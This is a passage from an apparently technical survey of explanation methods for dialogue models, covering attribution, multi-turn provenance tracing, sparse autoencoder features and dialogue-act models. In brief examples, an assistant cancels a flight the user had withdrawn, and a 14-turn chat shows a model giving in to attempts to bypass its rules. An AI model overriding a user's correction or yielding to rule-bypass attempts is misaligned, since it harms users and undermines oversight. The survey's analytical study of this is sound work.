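For the user study, the researchers took 200 conversations with messages of at least ten words and showed people only the top 20% of the words, with blanks for the rest. People had to choose the human reply from four candidates, which also included two turns from other conversations and one from the same conversation. In the example in the instructions, only "roses" and "cost" were left of "What would the roses cost me?", and the correct reply was "They are only $20 a dozen." Three crowdworkers answered each question for each method and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

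| Words ranked by | Correct choices (%) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03 | 3.35 |
| Shapley without weights | 53.65 | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97 | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37 | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52 | 2.97 |
| Attention | 34.75 | 2.81 |
| Random | 36.15 | 3.00 |

The 20-point gap between LERG_S and random words is too large to be chance, but the 2.4-point gap between LERG_S and the unweighted Shapley value is less certain. Tuan and colleagues call the smaller gap significant, but if we treat the roughly 600 answers per method as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. Only this comparison isolates the effect of the logarithm, since both methods drop the Shapley weights.

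People may have learned things from the words that had little to do with the model. Two of the three wrong candidates came from other conversations, so the topic is often enough to reject them. A worker who rejected only those two and then guessed between the remaining two would be right half the time. A program could pick the rarest words in each message without running a dialogue model, and those words might also identify the topic well. They would be a more demanding baseline than random words, many of which are "the" or "to".

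The workers also never saw the model's responses. They had to find a person's reply, which they could do by knowing how people talk. A method can therefore do well in this study by choosing words that are informative to people, whether or not the model relied on them.

### Explaining a reply the model did not give

LERG, too, explains the human reply. Tuan and colleagues chose this target partly because generators usually sample their tokens, so the response is only one of many that the model could have given. Mistakes early in a response also lead to more mistakes later. Measuring how certain the model is of a known human reply avoids both problems, as well as the need to deal with the enormous number of possible responses.

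These reasons support explaining one fixed text, but they give less support for choosing the human reply as that text. A model's response is also fixed once generated, and we can compute its log-probability in the same way. The formula for LERG_S doesn't depend on a person having written $y$, and the function in the published code accepts any output text. As for accumulating mistakes, people often want an explanation because a response went wrong. If a shop's chatbot answers "coat price" with the shop's opening hours, the grid for the correct answer won't show which word led to the wrong one.

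The derivation also assumes, oddly, that the human reply has a probability of 1 given the message, because the dataset contains only one reply to each message. But Tuan and colleagues begin from the observation that messages have many acceptable replies, and the dataset has only one because nobody collected the others. LERG_S makes sense without this assumption because it is a Shapley value computed on log-probabilities.

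Using the human reply as the target makes it possible to compare two models on the same text. A low score for "price" in the grid for a good answer, for example, would show that a model ignores the word it ought to use. The grids that Tuan and colleagues printed are mostly of interest for this reason. One links "hot potato" in the reply to a message about reducing the price of gasoline, and another links "thanks" to the polite "would like". A third links "carry" to "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage", which the researchers count as an error because a complete explanation would have grouped "carry-on luggage" together. They add that the fault could lie with either the model or the method, and advise readers not to rely fully on the explanations.

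A user study could also use the model's own response, by showing people the words that mattered for that response and asking them to pick it from a short list that also contains the human reply. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, decided against testing explanations by prediction, on the grounds that people cannot predict what a large language model will say. Picking a response from a short list is much easier, though, and if someone picked the human reply, the explanation would have failed to convey what was particular to the model.

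### The model's own response as the target

Work on large generators has mostly moved to explaining the response the model actually gave. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for instance, attributes the log-probability of a complete generated response to the words of the input. LERG_S divides up the same quantity, but for a different text $y$.

Scores for a generated response can be misread in a new way, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one and can receive credit too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If both the prompt and the earlier French words can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est". If the French words stay in the input but cannot receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct,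 but only the second is about the prompt. When a model with seven billion parameters answered 120 factual questions, 29% of the credit went to its own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. A reader who took these shares as an explanation of the whole answer would underestimate the question's influence.

Nguyen therefore wants every attribution to specify which quantity it explains and for which output, what it holds fixed, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit. LERG is clear by this standard. It explains the log-probability of a human reply, holds the reply's earlier tokens fixed, and credits only the message.

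*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that methods which score each step separately, with the earlier tokens held fixed, leave out the influence a prompt word can have on a late token through an earlier one. For example, the last word of "How much is it?" hardly seems to depend on the message. The attribution for the complete response is still correct in this respect, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the response and the influence on "How much" counts in the columns for those words. The omission matters when someone asks about one late token, such as a wrong name at the end of a long answer. The paper's method builds a graph of the influences between tokens and follows its paths back to the prompt.

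Even getting the scores to sum to the correct total can be hard. The model in Nguyen's experiment is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Integrated gradients follows a line from the reference input to the real one, and the network keeps switching sub-networks along that line, so the sum of the scores is far from the correct total. Holding the choice of sub-networks constant reduces the error a lot. Exact Shapley values sum to the correct total for any function.

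### Long inputs and models that return only text

Running a small model on LERG's thousand copies of a short remark is practical, but doing the same with a commercial assistant and a document of several pages is expensive. Many such assistants also return only text, without the probabilities LERG needs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for these conditions. It first scores whole sentences, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. To save model runs, it uses simplified versions of Shapley values and LIME. The first computes the Shapley value of each unit (a sentence, phrase or word) using only subsets of its near neighbours. The second fits LIME's linear formula to about five or ten altered copies of the message per unit, changing only a few units in each copy. For both, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units.

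If the probabilities are available, MExGen measures how much less likely the original response becomes when the input is altered, using the average log-probability per token. If not, it lets the model respond to the altered input and measures how similar the new response is to the original, for example with a separate language model. When a chat assistant samples its responses, this second measure needs a baseline, because two responses to the same unaltered message will also differ.

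The researchers tested MExGen on summaries and on questions about a passage, not on conversations. They removed up to 20% of the text, most important parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where higher is better:

| Task and model | MExGen, based on LIME | MExGen, based on Shapley | One unit removed at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, DistilBart (306 million parameters) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
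| News summaries, Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large (770 million) | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in a widely used software library. The gains over it are uneven, and removing one unit at a time does almost as well as the more elaborate methods on two of the three rows. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners considered explanations based on text similarity more faithful than those based on log-probability, but the automatic tests did not show this. The researchers note that the survey measured what people perceived.

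In the version published in 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen was also more faithful than asking a language model, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3, to rank the parts of its own input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to short answers from three chat models with seven to eight billion parameters, scoring the sentences of a passage and then the words of the highest-scoring sentence. *TokenShapley* (2025) is finer-grained and, like LERG, scores each pair of a token in the supplied text and a token in the response. It is meant for assistants that answer from web pages, so that users can check the source of a particular figure or name.

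### Replacing a word instead of deleting it

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses a log ratio like LERG's but leaves no gap in the message. For the prompt token at position $\mu$, it compares the probability of the response $r$ given the real prompt $p$ with an average over every token $v$ that could stand in that position:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\, P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})}$$

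Here $p_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ at position $\mu$, and $B(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to $v$ there, given all the prompt's other tokens. In "I want to buy a silk coat", the likely alternatives to "coat" would include "shirt" and "scarf", so the score measures what "coat" contributes beyond being something made of silk.

The alternatives include the real token, so the denominator is at least $B(p_\mu)\,P(r \mid p)$ and the score $A_\mu$ can never exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$. If "coat" has a probability of 0.5 given the rest of the message, its score cannot be higher than 0.69, however much the response depends on coats. This limit is reasonable if the score is meant to show what a word adds to the rest of the message. The score would mislead someone who reads it as the importance of the topic, because people often repeat the words that matter most and repeated words are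 easy to predict. The method also requires the model's probabilities, so it cannot be used with an assistant that returns only text. The evidence so far comes from seven prompts.

### Looking for a message that changes the response

Luss and colleagues avoid scores for single words altogether. Their method, CELL, looks for a slightly different prompt that leads to a clearly different response, and presents the new prompt and response as the explanation. With $x_0$ for the original prompt, it tries to

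$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \mathrm{LLM}(x_0), \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

where $f$ counts the edits and $g$ is any measure of the difference between the two responses that means something to the user. A separate language model fills in the words that CELL blanks out, so the new prompt usually reads like a normal one. That the edit changes the meaning, which is a problem for deletion tests, is the whole point here. In one case a chat model called political trends complex when the prompt mentioned right-wing conservatism, and gave the opposite answer when the prompt mentioned only conservatism.

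The main test used prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection made for testing the ethics of dialogue systems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, and the goal was to find one that contradicted the original. CELL succeeded for 75% to 85% of the prompts, depending on how random the model's sampling was. A baseline that asked a language model to rewrite the prompt succeeded for 12% to 15%.

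That comparison favours CELL, which tries many edits and keeps the one with the highest contradiction score, while the baseline has one attempt. Entailment classifiers both guide the search and judge the result. Chance could also play a part. If a model samples its responses, they may occasionally contradict each other even when the prompt is unchanged, and a search over many prompts is likely to pick up such cases. The success rate was indeed lowest at the two least random settings. Repeating the original prompt a few times would show how often such contradictions occur.

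Contradiction is also hard to use as a criterion for small talk. "Pizza tonight, then?" makes no claim that another reply could contradict, so explaining it would require another measure of difference. When Luss and colleagues apply CELL to conversations, they use a language model's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, and edit what the assistant said earlier until the rating of its next turn falls. In one conversation, the assistant treats a situation as an emergency, and its reply becomes less urgent once the edit removes the statement that a roommate was harming themself. The paper gives several examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often such an edit exists.

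## Attributing a response to earlier turns

When an assistant gives a puzzling answer late in a conversation, people usually want to know which earlier turn led to it before they ask about individual words. In 2019, Sankar and colleagues asked the broader question of whether small dialogue generators use the earlier turns at all. They trained the models on intact conversations, corrupted the history only at test time, and measured how much the perplexity of the human reply rose.

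### Damaging the history

The researchers tried ten kinds of damage. Five affected whole turns: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, dropping the last, or keeping only the last. The other five affected the words within every turn: shuffling them, reversing them, or deleting all the nouns, all the verbs or a random 30%. The models were a recurrent network (an LSTM), the same network with attention, and a transformer with two layers. Besides DailyDialog and Persona-Chat, the researchers used MutualFriends, in which two people work out which friend they have in common, and bAbI dialog, a set of artificial restaurant bookings. These are some of the rises in perplexity, averaged over five training runs:

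| Model and dataset | Perplexity, intact history | Only last turn kept | Turns shuffled | Nouns deleted | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention, DailyDialog | 29.65 | +4.76 | +2.54 | +2.22 | +2.82 |
| Transformer, DailyDialog | 28.73 | +3.28 | +0.82 | +2.60 | +0.15 |
| Transformer, Persona-Chat | 40.78 | +1.90 | +1.22 | +0.32 | +0.01 |
| LSTM without attention, MutualFriends | 14.17 | +1.44 | +1.42 | +0.61 | +0.31 |
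| LSTM with attention, MutualFriends | 10.60 | +32.13 | +1.24 | +3.28 | +2.35 |
| Transformer, bAbI dialog | 1.07 | +4.06 | +0.38 | +0.37 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the words within every turn raised the transformer's perplexity on DailyDialog by only 0.15, which makes a ten-token reply about 5% less probable. Across the 40 combinations of dataset and type of damage, the LSTM with attention was the most sensitive model in 24 and the transformer in 6. Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models leave much of the information they receive unused, and that the transformer may treat the history as an unordered bag of words.

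Rises in perplexity are hard to compare between datasets, though, because some of the small rises in the table are large relative to the starting perplexity. On the restaurant bookings, the transformer predicts every token with near certainty, so its perplexity starts at 1.07 and a rise of 0.38 is an increase of 36%. On DailyDialog, a rise of 2.60 is an increase of only 9%.

### Replies that don't need the history

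The study assumes that a model makes little use of information if destroying it hardly affects the model. This inference is valid only if the information would have helped predict the reply. "Thank you" fits almost any conversation, so even an ideal model should give it about the same probability when the history is scrambled.

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, built this observation into a training method. For a history $x$, a damaged copy $x'$ and a reply $y$, the reward is

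$$R = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

The reward is high for replies that depend on the history and almost zero for generic ones, even those written by a person. The method also penalises the model for producing a reply from the damaged history when $R$ is below a set margin. On DailyDialog, the average rise in perplexity when the history was damaged went from 2.71 to 3.69.

That gain is weak evidence that the model uses the history better. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.18 and 1.65, so some of the difference could be due to chance, and the training rewards the same kind of sensitivity that the test measures. $R$ is also low both for generic replies and for specific replies whose connection to the history the model doesn't capture, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

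MutualFriends provides a better check on the premise, because speakers need to remember what their partner has already said about the friends. Keeping only the last turn raised the perplexity of the LSTM with attention from about 11 to about 43. The perplexity of the LSTM without attention hardly changed, but it was already 14.17 with the earlier turns included. The LSTM with attention therefore predicted the replies better but lost its advantage without the earlier turns, which suggests that the LSTM without attention had failed to use them. On Persona-Chat and DailyDialog, the least sensitive model, the transformer, also had the lowest perplexity. Its insensitivity to word order may be a defect, or word order may be of little help in predicting those replies. Training a model on shuffled conversations would test this more directly.

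As with single words, a small rise can also hide real use of a turn, because another turn may contain the same information.

### How recent assistants use earlier turns

For chat assistants, the more pressing question is whether they use the history correctly. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested this on nine large models, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took problems with a checkable answer and wrote conversations that end with the user wanting that same problem solved. Along the way, the user adds a detail (the restaurant should be vegan), corrects one (Brooklyn, not New York) or switches to a related task (booking a table after looking for a restaurant). The original answer is still correct at the end, so no language model has to judge the result.

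On school mathematics problems, the nine models scored between 95.5% and 99% when everything was in one message, and between 73.5% and 83% after two changes of each kind. Task switches caused most of the drop. GPT 5.5 scored 99% with everything in one message, 96% with two added details, 97% with two corrections and 87.5% with two switches. Models also did worse when further details or corrections followed a switch than when they answered right after it. Tack and colleagues interpret this as difficulty combining what the user said before the switch with what came afterwards.

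Models struggle partly because they misidentify what the user currently wants. When asked to state this after each turn, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% after two switches. In writing database queries, GPT 5.5 scored 80% with a single message and 65% with switches. Giving it a correct summary of the user's wishes at every turn raised the score with switches to 75%. The older turns were still in the conversation and may have distracted the model.

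The losses were less consistent on other tasks. When repairing real software, DeepSeek V3.2's score did not fall, while GPT 5.1's dropped from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls. Such a result reflects how the model allocates its effort more than how it reads the history.

An assistant can also be misled by its own earlier answers. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. Each model answers every question once alone and once as the last question of a two- to five-turn conversation in which it writes all the answers. Most models got fewer facts right and made more false claims in the conversations. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to errors and other noise in the earlier answers, and found that giving the model retrieved documents could reverse it.

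The final question is identical in both conditions, so this comparison is good evidence that the history as a whole changes the answer. It cannot show which turn was responsible in a given conversation. An attribution method might correctly identify the assistant's own second answer as the source, but the user would still want to know where that answer came from.

### When one turn rests on another

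In an invented four-turn conversation, a user tells a travel assistant that she lands at six and needs an hour to get into the city. The assistant replies that she will be in the city by seven. She asks when to book dinner, and the assistant suggests half past seven.

The suggestion in turn 4 depends on the landing time in turn 1, but the assistant has already calculated the arrival time in turn 2. When it writes turn 4, it can take "seven" from turn 2 and has little need for turn 1. A method that scores all the earlier turns in one pass may therefore identify only turn 2 as the source. If the assistant had added wrongly and written "eight", a user shown only turn 2 as the explanation would see that dinner at half past eight fits an arrival at eight, and would not notice the mistake.

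Changing the input can also fail to identify the source of a response. Suppose we edit turn 1 so that she lands at eight. If we leave turn 2 unchanged, the assistant may well still suggest dinner at half past seven. If the assistant first regenerates turn 2, it will probably say nine there, and the suggested dinner time will change too. The landing time has a large indirect effect on the suggestion, through turn 2, and a small direct effect. Deletion tests that hold the rest of the history fixed measure only the direct effect.

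In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call the loss of the original source "provenance collapse". Their example is an airline's assistant that promises a customer a full refund from her travel insurance. A single pass gave its highest score to a tool result (text that an external program returns to the assistant) that confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. But the promise was based on the customer's statement that she was ill and on an insurance entry in her booking record, which the assistant had found using a user ID from near the start of the conversation.

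### Searching backwards

Tokengeist repeats an ordinary attribution method, turn by turn, until it reaches text that the assistant did not write. The search begins with a chosen part of a response, such as "half past seven". The base method gives every earlier sentence a score $a_i$, and each turn $T_k$ gets the score of its best sentence:

$$\hat a_k = \max_{i:\, s_i \in T_k} a_i$$

The search follows up to three turns with the highest scores. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

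- A user message or system prompt counts as a source, and the search stops there.
- A tool result leads by a fixed rule to the assistant turn that called the tool.
- An assistant turn becomes the new text to explain, and the search starts again from it.

The search goes at most eight steps deep. Pruning then keeps a link only if its score is at least 85% of the highest score among links from the same turn.

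With invented scores, the dinner example works like this:

| Earlier turn | Score for "half past seven" | Score for turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (user: landing time) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 (assistant: in the city by seven) | 0.12 | |
| 3 (user: when to book dinner) | 0.11 | |

The threshold for links from turn 4 is 0.85 · 0.12 = 0.102, so the search keeps turns 2 and 3 and discards turn 1. Turn 3 is a user message, so that branch ends there. Turn 2 is an assistant message, so the search repeats from there and reaches turn 1. The repeated search therefore finds both user turns behind the suggestion, whereas a single pass would have found only turn 3.

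These rules have two awkward consequences. First, the threshold is defined relative to the strongest link, so that link always passes, and with the default settings the search returns a source even when there is none. In the example, it would return turn 1 even if the assistant had invented the arrival time. Second, from the second step on, the search explains a whole turn. If turn 2 had also repeated the name of the user's hotel, the search could trace the dinner time to the message in which she named the hotel. The chain would then be misleading even though each link was correct. Tang and colleagues leave a search over parts of turns to future work.

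### What the traces agree with

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 target spans in 685 conversations. The conversations come from two existing collections, ConFETTI (109) and TauBench (576), in which assistants use tools to handle bookings, orders and similar requests. GPT-5.4 chose the targets, giving priority to specific facts such as dates and ID numbers. GPT-5.4 and three newer GPT models then independently drew a graph for each target, showing which turns it depends on, which turns those depend on, and so on.

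Three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95%, some with minor faults. An automatic check found formal defects in 18.9% of all the model's graphs, often a quotation that did not match the turn word for word. The three newer annotators worked from improved instructions. For most targets, the final graph contains exactly the same turns as at least one other annotator's graph. On 44 targets, no two of the newer annotators agreed well enough. One person judged those and eight borderline cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph. None of the final graphs has a formal defect.

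The researchers computed attributions with four open models of roughly four to eight billion parameters. When the base method was attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, source recall (the share of original sources that a method finds) rose from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94% with the repeated search. These ranges cover all four models on both collections, for the 3,592 targets not set aside for choosing settings.

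High source recall can hide a poor graph, because it does not count false sources. Edge F1 is stricter and combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links found. These are the results on TauBench, averaged over the four models:

| Base method | Source recall, single pass | Source recall, repeated | Edge F1, single pass | Edge F1, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
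| Average attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| Similarity of the texts | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| ContextCite | 24.0 | 78.2 | 17.1 | 48.6 |

The similarity method compares sentence vectors from a separate small network, without using the internals of the model being explained. It finds 76.5% of the sources, although most of its links are wrong. The high recall therefore comes largely from continuing the search until it reaches a user message. Finding the correct intermediate links requires a better base method, and even the graphs built with attention are far from perfect.

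Some of the agreement on links also arises because Tokengeist and the annotators follow the same rule, that a tool result depends only on the call that produced it. Adding that rule alone to a single pass accounted for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. It contributed almost nothing to source recall on TauBench.

Distance doesn't explain the failure of a single pass either, although attention to a system prompt does weaken as a conversation goes on. Even among sources at most four turns before the target on ConFETTI, a single pass found 65.0% of those with a direct link and 29.9% of those two or three links away. The repeated search found about 90% of both.

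The method could be especially useful for explaining wrong answers. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks an assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects herself and says to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancels the flight anyway. The right explanation for its confirmation is the original request, which it followed, not the correction. On targets with errors like this, the F1 for finding the source of the error rose from 0.16 with a single pass of attention to 0.66 with the repeated search.

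### What a trace shows about cause

The annotators judged what a passage depends on by reading the transcript, so agreement with their graphs is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Tang and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causes. In the main experiments, the attention weights come from a small model that reads the finished conversation and did not write it. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant turns in TauBench.

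The researchers therefore had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write the assistant turns themselves, as far as the recorded conversations allowed, and traced those turns. The repeated search was again far better than a single pass. On Llama's own version of TauBench, it raised source recall from 31.3% to 89.3%. This test used only targets for which the model had written every assistant turn on the path, and those tended to have shorter chains. In a sample of 36 turns, the weights that Tokengeist read matched those from the original generation almost exactly.

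That removes the doubt about whose attention it is, but it doesn't show that the weights explain the response, which is the older problem with attention. ContextCite comes closer to a causal test. It works much like LIME, but blocks attention to whole sentences instead of deleting words. Each link it finds is therefore based on an intervention, but only on a single step, with the later turns held fixed. Joining these links into a chain assumes that the relevant content passed through every step, which the hotel example shows may be false. To test a complete trace, researchers could change the landing time, have the assistant write turns 2 and 4 again, and check whether the dinner time changes.

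### Features averaged over a turn

Tokengeist identifies which turn mattered, but not what about that turn was important. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, look for this in the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds such a vector from a few directions, called features, chosen from a long learned list. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it most. Ordinary SAEs work on one token at a time, so a long conversation produces more features than anyone can read.

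The new version first averages the model's vectors $x_t$ over all the tokens of a turn $T$,

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and learns to rebuild the average from about 128 of 32,768 features. Whatever varies from token to token largely cancels, while the topic or tone of the turn remains. For the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the averaged features included one for wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. The features of an ordinary SAE covered digits and calculation but missed the error.

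The averaging also loses detail. A language model judged that the averaged features described a turn more fully in 87.9% of comparisons with other kinds of features. But when it had to pick the right text out of ten from the features alone, it was right 73.9% of the time with averaged features and 95.0% with the best version of the ordinary features. In the shop conversation, averaged features might show that the clerk is describing goods for sale, but they would be less likely to identify "handmade".

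To connect the features, Der and colleagues build an attribution graph for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each node is a feature in one turn at one of four layers. The weight of a link from feature $A$ to feature $B$ estimates the effect of $A$ on $B$ from gradients:

$$W_{A \to B} = \alpha_A \cdot \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \hat d_A \cdot g_t$$

Here $\alpha_A$ is the strength of $A$ in its turn $T_A$, $\hat d_A$ is its direction, and $g_t$ measures how sensitive $B$ is to the vector at token $t$. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long turns from dominating the graph, and it makes each weight an effect per token. If two links have equal weight, but one comes from a turn of 10 tokens and the other from a turn of 200, the formula implies that removing the feature from the whole turn would have about twenty times the effect in the longer one.

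One test used a system prompt of twelve paragraphs and eight questions, each meant to make one paragraph relevant. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than under a neutral question in all eight cases, but by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. A multiplication problem raised the share of the paragraph on mathematics from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph with the assistant's name had 20.2% under the neutral question. The shares for a single question would therefore be a poor guide to which paragraph matters for it, and only the comparison with another question is informative.

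The main demonstration is a conversation of 14 turns in which the model first refuses a user's requests, then gives in, and finally produces repetitive text. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. Automatic pruning kept the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output and the links responsible for 98% of the influence between nodes, which left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. Because this was still too much to read, the researchers started from the feature for repetitive text, followed strong links back by hand, and merged features with similar labels. This produced a short chain from the subjects of earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to bypass the model's rules, to the repetition.

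The chain is easy to follow, partly because people selected it. Other strong chains among the 110,000 links may support a different explanation. When the researchers tried the same with ordinary features, they reached ones such as "JSON" and rejected the path as incoherent, which is a judgement of plausibility. Der and colleagues list their reliance on hand-selected cases as a limitation.

They did test the links by intervention, on 300 other conversations of two to six turns. For each of the 40 strongest links between layers in a graph, they shifted the model's vectors slightly in the direction of the first feature throughout its turn and measured the change in the second. The effects nearly always had the predicted sign, and larger weights tended to go with larger effects. So the strong links describe causes inside the model, at least for small changes. Predicted and measured effects matched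 less well for averaged features than for ordinary ones, and the match got worse as conversations grew longer. All of the test conversations were much shorter than 14 turns.

These interventions also test only the effect on the second feature, not the effect on the response. Suppressing the features from the earlier turns of the 14-turn conversation and regenerating the model's last turn would show whether the repetition depends on those features.

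## Models that pass through a readable intermediate choice

Researchers extract features like these from a finished model and then have to work out what they mean. The alternative is to build a readable step into the model. It first picks something a person can understand, such as "ask a question", and then produces a response based on that choice. Lei and colleagues' classifier, which predicts a rating from selected words alone, applies this idea to the input. In dialogue, the choice usually concerns the response, for example what kind of remark it will be or what it will mention. (A written reason can play the same role, but it raises problems of its own.)

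### Causing the response or accompanying it

There are two ways to build such a model, and their output can look the same. In the first, the model computes a choice $a$ from the history $x$ and then computes the response $y$ from both:

$$a = \pi(x) \qquad\qquad y = g(x, a)$$

In the second, the model turns the history into a vector $\phi$ and computes the response and a readable item $k$ from it separately:

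$$\phi = f(x) \qquad\qquad y = g(\phi) \qquad\qquad k = h(\phi)$$

Suppose a model displays the label "question about price" next to the response "How much is it?" In the first design, the label may have helped produce the response, but in the second, removing the component that computes the label would not change the response.

The first design doesn't guarantee that the choice affects the response, because $g$ also receives the history and could produce the response without using $a$. We can test this by holding the history fixed, changing the choice and checking whether the response changes accordingly. Suppose we replace "question about price" with "question about size". If the response is still a question about price, the label doesn't explain it. If the response becomes "Thank you", the choice has an effect, but its name is misleading.

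### Dialogue acts

*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) uses seven dialogue acts. Six of them combine a form (statement, question or answer) with a decision to stay on the current subject or change it, and the seventh covers greetings, thanks and the like. A recurrent policy network picks the most probable act given the conversation so far. A second network generates the response from the last two turns, with the act placed in front of them as a special word. Anything said before those two turns can therefore influence the response only through the choice of act.

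The labels are noisy. Three annotators labelled 500 conversations from a Chinese forum with moderate agreement (0.45 after correcting for chance). A classifier trained on these labels then labelled nine million conversations used to train the dialogue model. The classifier was right 70.1% of the time, while the most common act made up 55.8% of the annotators' labels.

Xu and colleagues came close to running the swap test. They generated responses to the test conversations with each act in turn and measured some properties of the results:

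| Act | Words not found in the history | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, same subject | 9.1% | 5.57 |
| Question, same subject | 3.8% | 5.21 |
| Answer, same subject | 9.4% | 5.58 |
| Statement, new subject | 16.8% | 8.21 |
| Question, new subject | 15.2% | 5.85 |
| Answer, new subject | 16.6% | 8.42 |

If the generator ignored the act, the rows would be the same. Acts that change the subject also bring in more new words, as they should. But the researchers did not check whether the responses had the form the act called for, such as whether question acts produced questions. The only evidence that they did is anecdotal. In one conversation, a speaker cannot come to lunch because of a vacation. The act for a question on a new subject led to "What are you going to do for your vacation?", and the act for a statement on the current subject led to "I thought you were at work."

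The extra step did not make the responses worse. Human judges rated 27.9% of them as irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary generator with attention and 34.9% for the best of the other models. Xu and colleagues then trained the policy network further, with a reward that weighted conversation length twice as heavily as relevance. The share of bad responses rose to 34.1%, but the share in the top category also rose, from 24.4% to 27.3%. They kept the generator fixed during this training, so the change must have come from the choice of acts, which is further evidence that the acts affect the responses.

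After this training, 94.4% of simulated conversations contained a change of subject, up from 65.4%. "The model chose to change the subject" may correctly explain a response, but it omits why the model made that choice, which is that changing the subject tended to earn more reward.

### Codes learned without labels

Choosing acts by hand and labelling conversations takes work. *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018) describes a network that learns the categories instead. A recognition network turns each response into a short code, such as 1-4-2. Three positions with five possible values each give 125 codes. The recognition network does not receive the conversation history, so a code has to mean the same thing in every conversation.

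Codes of this kind tend to end up empty. The usual training method, a variational autoencoder, rebuilds each sentence $x$ from its code $z$ and adds a penalty for codes that stray from a fixed distribution $p(z)$. Zhao and colleagues showed that the average penalty has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(Z,X) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, $q(z \mid x)$ is the recognition network's distribution over codes for a sentence, and $q(z)$ is its average over all sentences. The first part, $I(Z,X)$, is the mutual information between codes and sentences, so the standard method penalises informative codes. The researchers dropped this part and kept the second. On a collection of news sentences, mutual information was zero with standard training and 1.18 with the new method.

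A person still has to name the codes. Two experts named each code after reading five of its utterances, using names such as "ask schedule info". Crowdworkers then judged whether other utterances with the same code fitted the name, and 71% to 75% did. These utterances came from conversations about appointments, weather and directions. On the everyday conversations of DailyDialog, the codes matched the annotators' dialogue act labels poorly, scoring at most 0.34 on a scale where 1 means that each code contains only one kind of act.

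A policy network samples a code based on the dialogue history, and the decoder generates a response starting from the sum of a history vector and a code vector. Zhao and colleagues warn that feeding in a code does not guarantee that the response reflects it, so they added a training loss that penalises the decoder when the recognition network assigns its response a different code. When they passed generated responses back through the recognition network, the code matched in 57.3% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, how the codes were learned and whether training included the extra loss.

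This test samples codes that suit the history, whereas a swap test would impose arbitrary ones. A decoder that ignored the code might therefore sometimes match it by chance. In the paper's DailyDialog results for codes learned by rebuilding the sentence, the policy network's most probable code was that of the human reply 35.8% of the time. If the network's probabilities are roughly in line with that accuracy, a decoder that ignored the code would match it at most about 36% of the time. The actual decoder matched it 93.6% of the time, so the code must have influenced the response.

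It is less certain that people would notice the influence, because the network that judged the responses also defined the codes, and the extra loss trained the decoder to score well with that network. Zhao and colleagues also did not compare the quality of the responses with those of a plain generator, so the codes' effect on quality is unknown. *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models* (2018) made the model's internal states discrete too, and reported only a slight drop in performance compared with the best neural models of the time.

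### Paths through a knowledge graph

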